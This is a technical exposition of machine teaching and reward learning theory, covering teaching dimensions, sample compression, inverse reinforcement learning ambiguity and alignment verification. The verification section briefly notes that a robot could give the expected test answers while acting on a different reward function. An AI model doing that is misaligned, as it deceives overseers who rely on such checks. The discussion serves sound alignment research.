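*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) describes a class of rules in which the simplest rule is the hardest to teach. For example, an AI might have 1,000 possible actions, at most one of which is forbidden. If one is forbidden, the teacher only has to show that one. If none is, the teacher has to show all 1,000, because after 999 permitted actions the last might still be forbidden. The teaching dimension is therefore 1,000, although the VC dimension is only 1 because no rule in the class forbids two actions. With a VC dimension that low, a learner can get an approximately correct rule from a modest random sample.

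Recursive teaching, which Sandra Zilles and colleagues proposed in 2011, avoids this problem. The teacher and learner first find the rules with the smallest teaching sets and remove them from the class. They then work out new teaching sets, which only need to distinguish the remaining rules from each other, and repeat until no rules are left. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set this process uses. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (Moran, Shpilka and colleagues, 2015) applies it to this class. The 1,000 rules that forbid one action need one example each, so they are removed first. Only "nothing is forbidden" remains, and it needs no examples because there are no other rules left to distinguish it from. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1. A learner that receives no examples concludes that nothing is forbidden, because otherwise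 the teacher would have shown it the forbidden action.

Preference-based teaching is another way to describe this. The teacher and learner agree on an order of preference among the rules, and the learner picks the most preferred rule that fits the examples. For finite classes, teaching with the best such order takes exactly as many examples as recursive teaching, as Simon (2025) notes in *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs*.

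In the running example, it helps if the learner prefers the rule with the most conditions. The acceptable outcome that meets only the three required conditions fits eight rules, one for each subset of the three, and the learner picks the strictest. One example is enough, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1, although the teaching dimension is 100. Valiant's striking-out learner has this preference built in, so it can learn from acceptable outcomes alone without over-generalising.

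Recursive teaching can't start on some infinite classes. Moran and colleagues give the example of a cut-off that can lie at any fraction on a line. Any finite set of examples leaves a gap between the highest accepted value and the lowest rejected one, and infinitely many cut-offs fit inside the gap. So although the VC dimension is 1, no rule in this class has a finite teaching set, and there is no easiest rule to remove first. A preference order still works. If the teacher and learner put all the fractions in a numbered list and prefer cut-offs that come earlier, only finitely many cut-offs are preferred to any given one. Two examples close enough to it, one on each side, rule them all out.

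### When examples become a code

A convention can also go too far, by letting the teacher use examples as a code for the rules. As Kirkpatrick and colleagues explain, a teacher and learner could number all the cases and all the rules, then use case number i to mean rule number i. The running example has 2^100 outcomes and 2^100 candidate rules, so one example would always be enough, whatever the rules were about. Learning theorists call this collusion, and this problem led Valiant to limit what a teacher may do.

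In 1996 Sally Goldman and David Mathias proposed a test for collusion that most later models of teaching have adopted. The labels must be true, and a learner that finds the target from the teaching set must still find it after receiving any more correctly labeled examples. The numbering trick fails this test because a second example is also the code for a second rule, and if both rules fit both labels, the learner can't tell which one the teacher means.

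Kirkpatrick and colleagues worked out the fewest examples that any teaching method can use while passing the test. Say that two rules clash if each of them fits the other's teaching set. A method can pass the test if and only if no two rules clash, and the proof is short:

- Suppose two rules clash. Both of them fit the two teaching sets combined. Since the combined set only adds true examples to each teaching set, the learner would have to output both rules at once, which is impossible.
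- Suppose no two rules clash. The learner can look for a rule that fits everything it has seen and whose full teaching set is among the examples. There is never more than one, because two such rules would clash. Further true examples can't change the answer.

The size of the largest teaching set in the best such arrangement is called the no-clash teaching dimension.

A no-clash convention can need fewer examples than a preference order. Suppose someone is free to travel in two neighboring seasons, with winter counting as next to spring. Normally the person has to name both seasons, but under a no-clash convention they name only the earlier one, so "spring" means spring and summer, while "winter" means winter and spring. Both pairs include spring, but only the second includes winter, so the two don't clash. No fixed order of preference could produce this convention, because the learner would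 have to prefer each pair to the one before it, all the way around the circle of seasons.

| Hypothesis class | VC dimension | Teaching dimension | Recursive | No-clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any subset of 100 conditions required | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| At most one of 1,000 actions forbidden | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Free in two neighboring seasons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Any rule at all over 1,000 cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

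The last row of the table matters most for human values, because it shows that a helpful teacher can't make up for a learner with no prior restriction on what values can look like. When every way of labelling the cases is a candidate rule, even the best convention saves only half of the examples. If two rules differ on only one case, that case must be in the teaching set of at least one of them, or they would clash. With 1,000 cases, each rule has 1,000 such neighbors. Each pair of neighbors needs at least one example between them, so the average teaching set has at least 500 examples.

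Good conventions can also be hard to find. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that a computer can check in linear time whether the recursive teaching dimension of a class is 1, but show that the same check for the no-clash dimension is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney (2026) strengthen this result in *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs*. They represent each rule by a point in a network together with its neighbors, a format that can express any finite class, and show that under a standard assumption the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the network.

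### Does a low VC dimension make a class easy to teach?

Since VC dimension governs how many examples approximate learning needs, Moran and colleagues describe the open question as whether exact teaching is much harder than approximate learning.

In any class of N rules, at least one has a teaching set of at most log₂ N examples. To find it, the teacher repeatedly picks a case on which the remaining rules disagree and gives it the label that fewer of them assign. Each example eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so at most log₂ N examples single out one rule. Recursive teaching can then remove that rule and repeat the process with the rest. Moran and colleagues replaced log N in this bound with log log N, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the VC dimension, d. Xi Chen and colleagues then removed the dependence on N entirely.

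Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, lowered the bound to about 39.4d² − 3.6d. Their proof fixes the labels of a few cases so that as few rules as possible, but at least one, remain. The remaining rules can't vary much on any small group of cases, because otherwise a different set of labels would have left fewer. The proof repeats this step with smaller and smaller groups until only one rule remains. The number of steps is proportional to d, and each step adds at most a number of examples proportional to d, so the total is at most proportional to d².

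For small classes, this bound is far above the known values. At d = 2 it allows 150 examples, but Hu and colleagues report that the true worst case is between three and six. No general bound can be as low as the VC dimension, because in 1999 Christian Kuhlmann found classes whose recursive teaching dimension is 3/2 of their VC dimension. Chen's team used automated logic solvers to find classes with a ratio of 5/3. Such classes seem to be rare, since Hu and colleagues showed that a large class of randomly drawn rules almost certainly has a recursive teaching dimension below its VC dimension. It is still unknown whether some constant multiple of d is always enough, but Simon proved that d is enough for two families of classes built from networks.

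The no-clash dimension is never larger than the recursive one, and nobody has found a class in which it exceeds the VC dimension. Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, announced a proof that it never does for finite classes, but the argument has a gap. Their method removes rules in rounds. In each round it looks for sets of d labelled cases that fit exactly one remaining rule, uses each set to teach the rule it fits, and removes those rules. This is a recursive teaching plan, so the proof would also show that the recursive teaching dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, but it does in Kuhlmann's classes. The error is in a lemma stating that every round finds at least one such set. In a class with VC dimension 2 and recursive teaching dimension 3, the method eventually reaches a round in which every pair of labelled cases fits either no remaining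 rule or more than one.

In *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (October 2026), Khazaliya and Kuske still treat the question as open, but they settle it for one family of rules. Each rule in this family consists of a point and its neighbors in a network that can be drawn without crossing lines. Two examples are enough to teach any of these rules, down from the limit of five set by Bhore and colleagues.

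### Shrinking a record of judgements

Sample compression is a related problem in which the helpful party can choose only from cases that already have labels. The aim is to keep a few cases from a long record so that a fixed procedure can use them to recover every label in the record. Moran and colleagues illustrate this with an interval on a line. Given 100 labelled points, the helper needs to keep only the leftmost and rightmost points inside the interval. Similarly, the striking-out learner can usually work out all 400 labels in the booking record from four well-chosen acceptable bookings.

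Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced sample compression in 1986. They proved that a class whose records always compress to a fixed size is PAC learnable, and asked whether every PAC learnable class compresses to a size that depends only on its VC dimension, d. Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that it does, but the size in their scheme grows exponentially with d. In November 2026 Cai, Gupta and colleagues, in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, reduced it to the order of d² log² d examples, plus a small amount of extra information. An AI system found the proof by itself, without hints, at a cost of about $344. Its first scheme needed on the order of d^16 examples, and it reduced that number in several steps. Cai, Gupta and colleagues then simplified the proof.

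The scheme keeps two groups of cases, one used without labels and one with them. The unlabelled cases sort the candidate rules into cells, so that rules in the same cell agree on all of these cases, and a fixed ordering picks one representative from each cell. The labelled cases determine how much weight each representative gets in a vote that reproduces every label in the original record. Most of the proof concerns how to choose the unlabelled cases. Each round either ends the process or adds cases that split the cells more finely, raising a measure of their spread by at least 1/128 of a bit. The measure can't keep rising at that rate, so the process stops after about d log d rounds.

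For value learning, this means a long record of someone's verdicts can always be reduced to a list of precedents whose length doesn't depend on the length of the record. If no rule in the class fits all the verdicts, a version of the scheme still makes no more mistakes on the record than the best rule in the class. The result limits the size of the list but not the computing time needed to find or use it. The weighted vote may also produce a rule outside the class, and the earlier restaurant rankings showed how a majority of sensible rules can be incoherent. *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) gives a scheme that always returns a member of the class, but its size is again exponential in d. The conjecture that a size proportional to d is always enough remains open, whether or not the scheme must return a member of the class.

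### People don't choose minimal examples

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, compared this theory with how people teach. They asked volunteers to teach a robot a concept that depends on a cut-off along a single scale. According to the theory, a teacher should give two examples, the closest ones on either side of the cut-off. The volunteers used three strategies, but not this one. Some started with clear cases at the extremes and worked towards the borderline. Khan and colleagues argue that this makes sense for a teacher who wants to reduce the learner's expected error after each example, without knowing how many more there will be.

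An AI that expects minimal teaching sets could badly misread such a teacher. Suppose someone with a $500 limit starts by approving a $50 flight. If the AI assumes that people choose borderline examples, it may conclude that the limit is just above $50.

Teachers can also misjudge learners, but *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018) studies a teacher who knows exactly how the learner works. The learner sets a cut-off halfway between the highest example on the lower side and the lowest example on the upper side. Given n random examples, its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If a teacher who knows the true cut-off picks one example from each side, choosing the pair whose distances from the cut-off are most nearly equal, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n². With 100 random prices between $0 and $1,000 and a true limit of $500,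 the learner would typically be off by about $5 using all of them and by a few cents using the best pair.

However, the best pair may be something like $130 and $870, which is informative only to a learner that takes the midpoint. A more cautious learner, which never accepts a price above the highest one the teacher approved, would set its limit at $130, whereas it would have set it at about $490 given all 100 prices. Ma and colleagues describe this kind of teaching as coding for a known decoder. If the teacher is wrong about how the learner interprets examples, carefully chosen ones can be much worse than random ones.

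### Is a shared convention a fault or a help?

Theorists try to rule out collusion because they want to measure how hard a rule is to teach. Someone instructing an AI only wants to be understood, and people constantly rely on conventions for that. A guest who says "I don't eat nuts" expects the host to infer that bread is fine. In practice, it matters whether both sides are following the same convention and what happens if they aren't.

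In the running example, a convention that the learner prefers strict rules reduces the teaching set from four examples to one. The four examples work with any learner that outputs a rule fitting the labels, because only one rule fits. The single example, an acceptable outcome, works only if the learner prefers strict rules. Otherwise, the learner might choose any of the eight rules that fit, seven of which are too permissive, including one that accepts everything.

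Misunderstandings in the other direction are less dangerous here. Suppose the learner chooses strict rules, but the person doesn't know this and shows it an ordinary acceptable booking that meets about half the conditions. The learner will then require about 50 conditions and reject good bookings. It becomes less strict as it sees more acceptable bookings, and in the meantime it accepts nothing the person would reject.

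The recursive convention for forbidden actions is riskier because the AI takes silence to mean that all 1,000 actions are allowed. It will do so even if the person forgot to mention the forbidden action or doesn't know that silence has a meaning. A learner using the original teaching dimension doesn't rely on this convention, so it would keep treating each action as possibly forbidden until it had seen enough examples, which could take up to 1,000.

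Goldman and Mathias's test is also useful for judging conventions between people and AI systems. People often add another true example after they have already made their point, and the extra example won't lead a system that passes the test away from the right answer. But this protection starts only once the person has given the whole teaching set. In the seasons example, a person who is free in spring and summer might mention summer first, and the AI would conclude that the person is free in summer and autumn. The AI will correct itself if the person then mentions spring, but otherwise it will plan a trip for the wrong months.

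## Demonstrations and the limits of inferring a reward function, from 2000

People often show what they want by doing it. If someone walks around a flower bed instead of across it, an AI watching them can learn something about how they feel about flower beds, without any labelled cases or answers to questions. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function that would explain behavior like this, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behavior that earns the most reward. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published its basic theory in 2000. They assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally, which real people often fail to do.

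The theory describes a task as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

### Many rewards explain one walk

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a grid of six squares in two rows of three. Home is the top-left square. Suppose the top-middle square is a flower bed, the others (including home) are path, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A person starting at the top right could get home in two steps by crossing the bed, but takes four steps along the bottom row instead.

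Let p be the reward for being on a path square and f the reward for being in the bed. The direct route is worth p + 0.9f + 0.81p. The detour is worth p(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656), or about 4.095p. If the person acts optimally, the detour is worth at least as much as the direct route, so f ≤ 2.539p. The person also goes home instead of lingering on the path, so p can't be positive. Even if the AI watched this person walk home from every square, it would learn only these two inequalities.

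Many pairs of rewards satisfy both:

- p = −1 and f = −3
- p = −10 and f = −30
- p = −1 and f = −1,000
- p = 0 and f = 0

The second pair is the first in different units, so the two always lead to the same behavior. The third can lead to different behavior. If roadworks made the detour two squares longer, a person with the first pair would cross the bed, but a person with the third would still walk around it. The last pair fits any behavior, because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one route to another.

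Ng and Russell showed that optimal behavior always produces inequalities of this kind. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w. If a person in state s takes action a when action b was available, then:

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here μ(s, a) is the expected discounted amount of each feature the person encounters by taking action a in state s and then following their usual policy. At the top right of the grid, μ is about (4.095, 0) for the detour and (1.81, 0.9) for the direct route, where the first number is for path and the second is for flower bed. Setting all the weights to zero satisfies every such inequality.

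### What unlimited feedback would leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied identifiability, which is whether unlimited feedback of a given kind would single out the target. One obstacle is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It changes a reward function R into another function R′:

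R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s, and the potential Φ can be any number for each state, except that it is zero where the task ends. Suppose Φ is 10 for the bottom-middle square of the grid and zero elsewhere. Stepping onto that square now earns an extra 9 points, and leaving it loses 10. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. Over a whole walk, the added points cancel except for the potential of the starting square, which the walker can't change. Someone reading R′ might think the walker especially values the bottom-middle square, although R and R′ lead to the same behavior.

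This holds however the environment works, but only if the discount factor stays the same. If a system learned R′ and then planned with γ = 0.5, stepping onto the square and off again would be worth 9 − 5 = 4 extra points, and the system might go out of its way to do it.

A second kind of ambiguity is more dangerous. Suppose a traveller chooses an airline whose flights arrive late 20% of the time. If arriving on time is worth 10 and arriving late is worth −20, the choice is worth 4 on average. It would also be worth 4 if arriving on time were worth 0 and arriving late +20. The traveller's choices depend only on the average, so they can't show which reward function is true. But if the airline's flights start arriving late 60% of the time, the choice is worth −8 under the first reward function and +12 under the second. An AI that had learned the second would keep booking that airline and would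 rate it higher than before.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for any choice whose outcome probabilities differ between the old and new environments. Whatever values one picks for those choices, some reward function gives them and still fits the demonstrations perfectly. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the result of an action as well as on the action and the state where it was taken. Ruling this out removes the ambiguity, but requires assuming that the traveller doesn't mind how a given choice turns out.

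The table shows what remains unknown after unlimited feedback in one environment, leaving aside events that can't happen there.

| Feedback | What the learner still can't determine | Enough to act optimally in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions of an optimal demonstrator | Everything except which actions are best | Yes |
| Actions of a demonstrator who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible results | Yes |
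| Exact scores for whole episodes | Potential shaping with zero potential at the start | Yes |
| Comparisons of whole episodes, with random errors | Potential shaping with equal potential at every start | Yes |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length, with random errors | Nothing | Yes |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length, without errors | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero | Not always |

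The first row assumes that a demonstrator with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them. This rules out the constant zero reward, which would make every action equally good.

In the last two rows, feedback with errors is more informative than feedback without them, because the error rate shows how strong a preference is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who picks the better option 73% of the time values it 1 point more, but if they always pick it, a learner can infer only that they prefer it. A learner that has only the order of preferences may be unable to tell which risks to take. It might have learned that the traveller prefers arriving on time to arriving late, and arriving late to a cancelled flight, but not whether a faster connection is worth a 5% chance of cancellation. Skalse and colleagues warn that the extra information depends heavily on people making errors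 in exactly the way the model assumes.

Combining two kinds of feedback helps if each can determine something about the reward function that the other can't. However, most kinds leave similar ambiguities when collected in a single environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting feedback in several.

### Watching the same person in different situations

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already separated the harmless ambiguities from the rest. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that two reward functions lead to the same behavior in every possible environment only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. They call this ambiguity "representational" and see no reason to resolve it. They put the constant zero reward in the same category, because no experiment can exclude it. They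 call the remaining ambiguity "experimental", meaning that behavior in some other environment would resolve it.

If the learner can design any environment, it needs only a few environments. Amin and Singh's method first finds the states the person values most and least with a knockout tournament, in which each environment offers choices between pairs of states. Then, for every other state, it offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. It adjusts the odds to find the point at which the person would switch, which gives the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

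That number is so small because the learner sees what the person would do in every state of each environment. The 20 environments contain nearly 800 choices, which would take about 13 hours at one minute each. Under the counting limit, no method based on two-way choices could do much better, because recording the values of 98 states to this accuracy takes more than 500 bits.

Because few learners can change their environment that freely, Amin and Singh also tested one that could only add walls to a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the simulated demonstrator, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. Even in the best result from a single maze, the learner misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points. In another test, the learner chose each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, assuming the demonstrator would respond in the least informative way.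 After 25 mazes, its largest error was about 0.27, compared with about 0.97 when the mazes were chosen at random.

Usually the learner cannot choose the situations it faces. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) models an agent that does a series of tasks for the same person. The agent knows the goal of each task, such as parking a car, but not the standards the person applies to every task, such as not boxing in other drivers. It proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, it counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what they would have done.

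The agent keeps track of an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that contains every set of weights the person might have. It acts on the weights at the center. A mistake shows that the true weights lie on one side of a plane through the center, so the agent replaces the ellipsoid with the smallest one that contains that half. With 10 weights, this removes at least 4% of the volume each time. The true weights and their close neighbors always survive, so the volume can't shrink forever. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most:

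2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

With 10 weights between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes, regardless of the number or order of the tasks. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method will make a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε). If the person can show only a single run of the task instead of a complete policy, the limit rises by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

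The agent can stop making mistakes without identifying the person's reward function. As long as the task stays the same, it can copy the first demonstration, and the remaining ambiguities do no harm. When the task changes, the agent may make a new mistake, and the bound limits only the number of mistakes, not their severity.

### Learning the three conditions by watching

In the running example, every trip that the AI watches someone book is an acceptable outcome, so the striking-out method applies. If the bookings are as varied as random acceptable outcomes, 11 bookings are usually enough. The traveller makes no extra effort, because they would have found and booked the trips anyway.

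Real bookings are less varied. If the traveller always leaves from the nearest airport out of habit, the AI will never rule out that airport as a required condition, however many bookings it sees. An AI that could design the situations, as Amin and Singh's learner does, could offer the traveller 100 choices, each between staying at home and booking a trip that fails a single condition. A traveller who prefers an acceptable trip to staying at home, and staying at home to an unacceptable trip, will book 97 of the trips and refuse the other three. By Amin and Singh's way of counting, this is one demonstration, but it takes 100 decisions, four times as many as the 25 membership queries, because the AI can't adjust later choices in light of earlier ones.

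### Choosing demonstrations that teach

A teacher who knows the reward weights can pick the most informative demonstrations, which is the equivalent of finding a small teaching set. Brown and Niekum's algorithm does this in four steps:

1. It computes the optimal policy for the teacher's weights, and the expected feature counts μ for every action in every state.
2. It writes down all the inequalities that this policy implies, and uses linear programming to remove any that follow from the others.
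3. It generates possible demonstrations from each starting state and notes which of the remaining inequalities each one reveals.
4. It picks the demonstration that reveals the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeats this until it has covered them all.

In the flower-bed grid, two inequalities remain after the second step, p ≤ 0 and f ≤ 2.539p. A walk from the bottom-middle square shows that p ≤ 0. It also shows that f ≤ p, because the person avoided the bed when going through it would have taken the same number of steps, but this is weaker than f ≤ 2.539p. A walk from the top right shows both remaining inequalities, so the algorithm picks it and stops. If each pair of rewards is drawn as an arrow on a graph of p against f, the first walk leaves a 45-degree range of possible directions and the second leaves about 21.5 degrees.

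The last step is a standard shortcut for the set cover problem, and it may pick more demonstrations than necessary. Brown and Niekum tested the algorithm on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action in a single state. They compared it with an earlier method by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes that picks demonstrations to shrink the estimated volume of the remaining reward functions.

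| Method | Average number of demonstrated actions | Wrong actions after learning | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| Set cover without removing redundant inequalities | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| Random actions from the optimal policy | 17.7 | 10.1% | Almost none |
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | Nearly 3 hours |

In these results, Brown and Niekum's algorithm used about as many demonstrations as random selection but led to one-fifteenth as many wrong actions, although they say it needs far fewer demonstrations. The volume method stopped too early, partly because showing two equally good actions in one state reduces the volume to zero even when much of the reward function is still unknown.

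A learner that knows the teacher is choosing carefully can also learn from what the teacher leaves out. Brown and Niekum built one that favors reward functions under which the demonstrations look both optimal and informative. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it needed fewer well-chosen demonstrations than a standard learner. Like the conventions in earlier teaching models, this can backfire if the person is doing the task without trying to teach.

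The first step of the algorithm requires the teacher's weights as numbers. A person who could supply them could give them to the AI directly, so the algorithm is most useful for measuring how few demonstrations could be enough.

### Checking a reward can cost less than learning it

Once a robot has learned a reward function, a person may want to check it before relying on it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, count a robot as aligned if everything it considers optimal is also optimal under the person's reward function. They assume that the robot acts optimally for its own reward function, and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same k features. The number of questions needed depends on what the robot can report:

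| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed for an exact check |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 |
| Its reward for particular states | At most k |
| Its estimates of long-term value | At most k(m + 1), where m is the largest number of states that one action can lead to |
| Its preference between two courses of action | Enough to cover the inequalities, and only two in one small grid |
| Its action in particular states | No number is enough |

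In the flower-bed grid, two preference questions are enough to prove alignment. The tester asks whether the robot would rather go home or wait on the path, and whether it would rather take the detour or cross the bed. The robot must strictly prefer the right answer to each, which rules out a reward that is zero everywhere. Actions alone can't prove alignment, because a robot that is indifferent between the two routes might take the detour during the test and cross the bed the next day.

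If the tester can design environments and see the robot's whole policy in each, two environments are enough to check approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function. Learning a reward function this way takes a number of environments that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Checking probably takes fewer environments because, in terms of Amin and Singh's gambles, a learner has to search for the odds at which the person would switch, while a tester already knows them. The tester can make every gamble slightly worse than the state it replaces in one environment, and slightly better in the other. A robot with the right values will refuse all the gambles in the first and accept all of them in the second.

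This saving depends on the tester knowing the reward function explicitly, which most people don't. Brown and colleagues therefore collect a person's preferences first and then turn them into a test. In a driving simulator with a simulated person, some tests were 100% accurate, including one that used only six questions selected from 100 preferences. Accuracy improved little after the first 50 preferences. In a small pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate. Testing the first robot this way takes at least as much human effort as teaching it the values would, since someone has to supply the preferences, but the same test then works for any number of robots. The tests also rely on honest answers, so a robot that gave the expected answers but acted on a different reward function would pass.

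### When teacher and learner see different features

All of these methods assume that the learner can perceive whatever the teacher cares about. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, show what can happen when it can't, using a corridor of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal teacher heads right and then moves back and forth between the two best cells. The learner tries to match how often the teacher is in the middle cell, and it can do this equally well by heading left and moving between the two worst cells. It would then average −0.75 per step in the long run, compared with the teacher's +0.75.

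A deliberately worse demonstration is safer here. If the teacher moves between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner might copy this correctly and average +0.25, or it might choose the mirror image and average −0.25. A teacher who knows that the learner is missing something may therefore get better results by demonstrating behavior that is less than ideal.

Haug and colleagues measure the problem with teaching risk, which is the length of the part of the teacher's weight vector that the learner can't perceive, divided by the length of the whole vector. In the corridor the risk is 1, the maximum, because the only cell the learner can recognize has a reward of zero. If the teacher makes the rightmost cell recognizable, the risk falls to √0.6, or about 0.77. Making the leftmost cell recognizable as well reduces it to about 0.45. When the learner matches the teacher perfectly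 on the features it can perceive, their true performances differ by at most the teaching risk multiplied by the distance between their full feature counts. Teaching the learner a new feature can reduce the risk, but more demonstrations of the same policy don't.

Haug and colleagues therefore let the teacher add features one at a time, for example by installing a sensor, always choosing the one that reduces the risk most. In simulated grids with 100 features, this worked much better than adding features at random, and almost as well as a far slower method that simulated the learner's training with each available feature before choosing one. In a smaller grid, the first features chosen were usually the squares with large rewards or large penalties. To calculate the risk, however, the teacher has to know which features the learner lacks, and a person watching a robot copy them successfully may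 have no sign that anything is missing.

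## Choosing which cases to ask about, and comparing pairs, from 2005

In active learning, the learner has a large pool of unlabelled real cases and chooses which ones the teacher should label. This avoids the strange made-up cases that membership queries can involve. Unlabelled cases are usually easy to collect, so theorists mostly count how many labels the learner needs.

Choosing which cases to ask about can greatly reduce the number of labels an AI needs. Suppose an AI has a pool of 1,023 flights that differ only in price, and a traveller accepts any flight up to some limit. The limit could fall in 1,024 places in the price order. The AI repeatedly asks about the middle flight among those it is still unsure of. If the traveller accepts it, every cheaper flight is acceptable too, and if not, every more expensive one is also unacceptable. Each answer halves the number of possible places,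 so ten labels are enough to classify all 1,023 flights. Halving the tolerated error roughly doubles the number of random labels a PAC learner needs, but it adds only one label to this search.

In the example with 100 conditions, the pool limits what the learner can ask. The 25-question search relied on specially designed outcomes, and a pool of 400 random bookings almost certainly contains no outcomes like them. The number of labels needed is therefore between the counting minimum of 18 and the roughly 88 that random labelling takes when each condition holds in half of all cases.

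### A narrow exception removes the saving

In 2005, Sanjoy Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* showed that the saving can vanish once a linear rule has two features instead of one. A linear rule accepts a case when a weighted sum of the case's features passes a threshold. The construction puts the cases on a circle, like departure times on a 24-hour clock face. A straight line across the face separates the times the rule accepts from those it rejects, so the rule can reject one unbroken stretch of the day.

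Suppose the day is split into 100 slices of about 14 minutes each, and the traveller might accept every departure time or reject exactly one slice. When the traveller accepts a time, the AI learns only that the slice containing it isn't the rejected one. It needs about 50 labels to have an even chance of finding a rejected slice, and 100 to be sure that there isn't one. In general, if each slice holds a share ε of the cases, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/ε, as it is when the cases are chosen at random. This is the same difficulty as in the password problem, and it arises here in a class whose VC dimension is only 3.

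Other rules in the same class take few labels to learn. If the traveller rejects a third of the day, the AI will find both an acceptable and an unacceptable time after three or four labels on average by asking at random. It can then find the ends of the rejected stretch with two binary searches, and about 18 labels in total are enough for an error of 1%. But the AI doesn't know in advance whether the rejected stretch is wide or narrow, and a narrow exception may be the part of someone's values that matters most.

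Dasgupta's general measure of difficulty is the splitting index, ρ. Before it can stop, the learner must rule out at least one rule from every pair of candidates that disagree on more than a share ε of cases. A case splits these pairs well if it removes a large share of them whichever label it gets. If the best available cases guarantee removing only a share ρ, the learner needs at least about 1/ρ labels and, ignoring logarithmic factors, at most about d/ρ, where d is the VC dimension. The splitting index is 1/2 for the price limit and about ε for the narrow slices.

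Dasgupta also found that a few unusual cases can overcome this problem. In one example, a tiny share of the cases in the pool have labels that show which way the line across the clock faces, but not how far it is from the center. Once the AI has learned the direction, it can tell where to look for the rejected slice. But it may have to collect an enormous pool to find one of these cases. Comparing two ordinary cases gives the same information, because the line's distance from the center cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

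### Which case is further from the line?

In *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017), Kane, Lovett and colleagues let the learner ask for labels and ask which of two cases has the higher score. The score is the weighted sum minus the threshold, so it is positive for acceptable cases and negative for unacceptable ones. If both cases are acceptable, the one with the higher score lies further from the boundary. For instance, a film service can ask whether someone liked a film and which of two films they liked more.

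On the clock face, the AI first asks whether the traveller prefers leaving at 3 a.m. or 3 p.m. The answer shows which half of the day contains the least-liked time. Seven such comparisons narrow 100 slices down to one, because 2^7 is 128. The AI then asks for a single label, on that least-liked slice. If the traveller accepts it, they accept all the others too. Eight questions can therefore replace 100 labels, provided that the traveller's liking falls smoothly towards one time of day.

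For points anywhere on a plane, Kane and colleagues give a method that works in rounds:

1. The learner picks 30 random points that it can't yet label and asks for their labels.
2. It uses at most 30 comparisons to find the acceptable point closest to the boundary, q, and the closest unacceptable one.
3. It draws the smallest polygon around the acceptable points. Let p and r be the corners next to q. Both score at least as high as q, so moving from q towards either of them never lowers the score. Every point in the wedge between those two directions must therefore be acceptable.
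4. It does the same on the unacceptable side, and repeats the process with the points that remain.

Each round has at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining points, so a pool of a million points takes at most about 2,400 questions on average. With labels alone, the learner may have to ask about nearly every point. The guarantee is useful only for large pools, because with 1,023 points the limit is about 1,200 questions, more than labelling every point would take.

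### Inference dimension

Kane and colleagues explain this saving with a measure they call the inference dimension. It is the smallest number k such that, in any set of k cases, the learner could work out the label of at least one from the labels and comparisons of the others. For a price limit, k is 3. If the middle-priced of three flights is within the limit, the cheapest must be too, and if it is over the limit, so is the most expensive. When the boundary is a straight line on a plane, k is 5.

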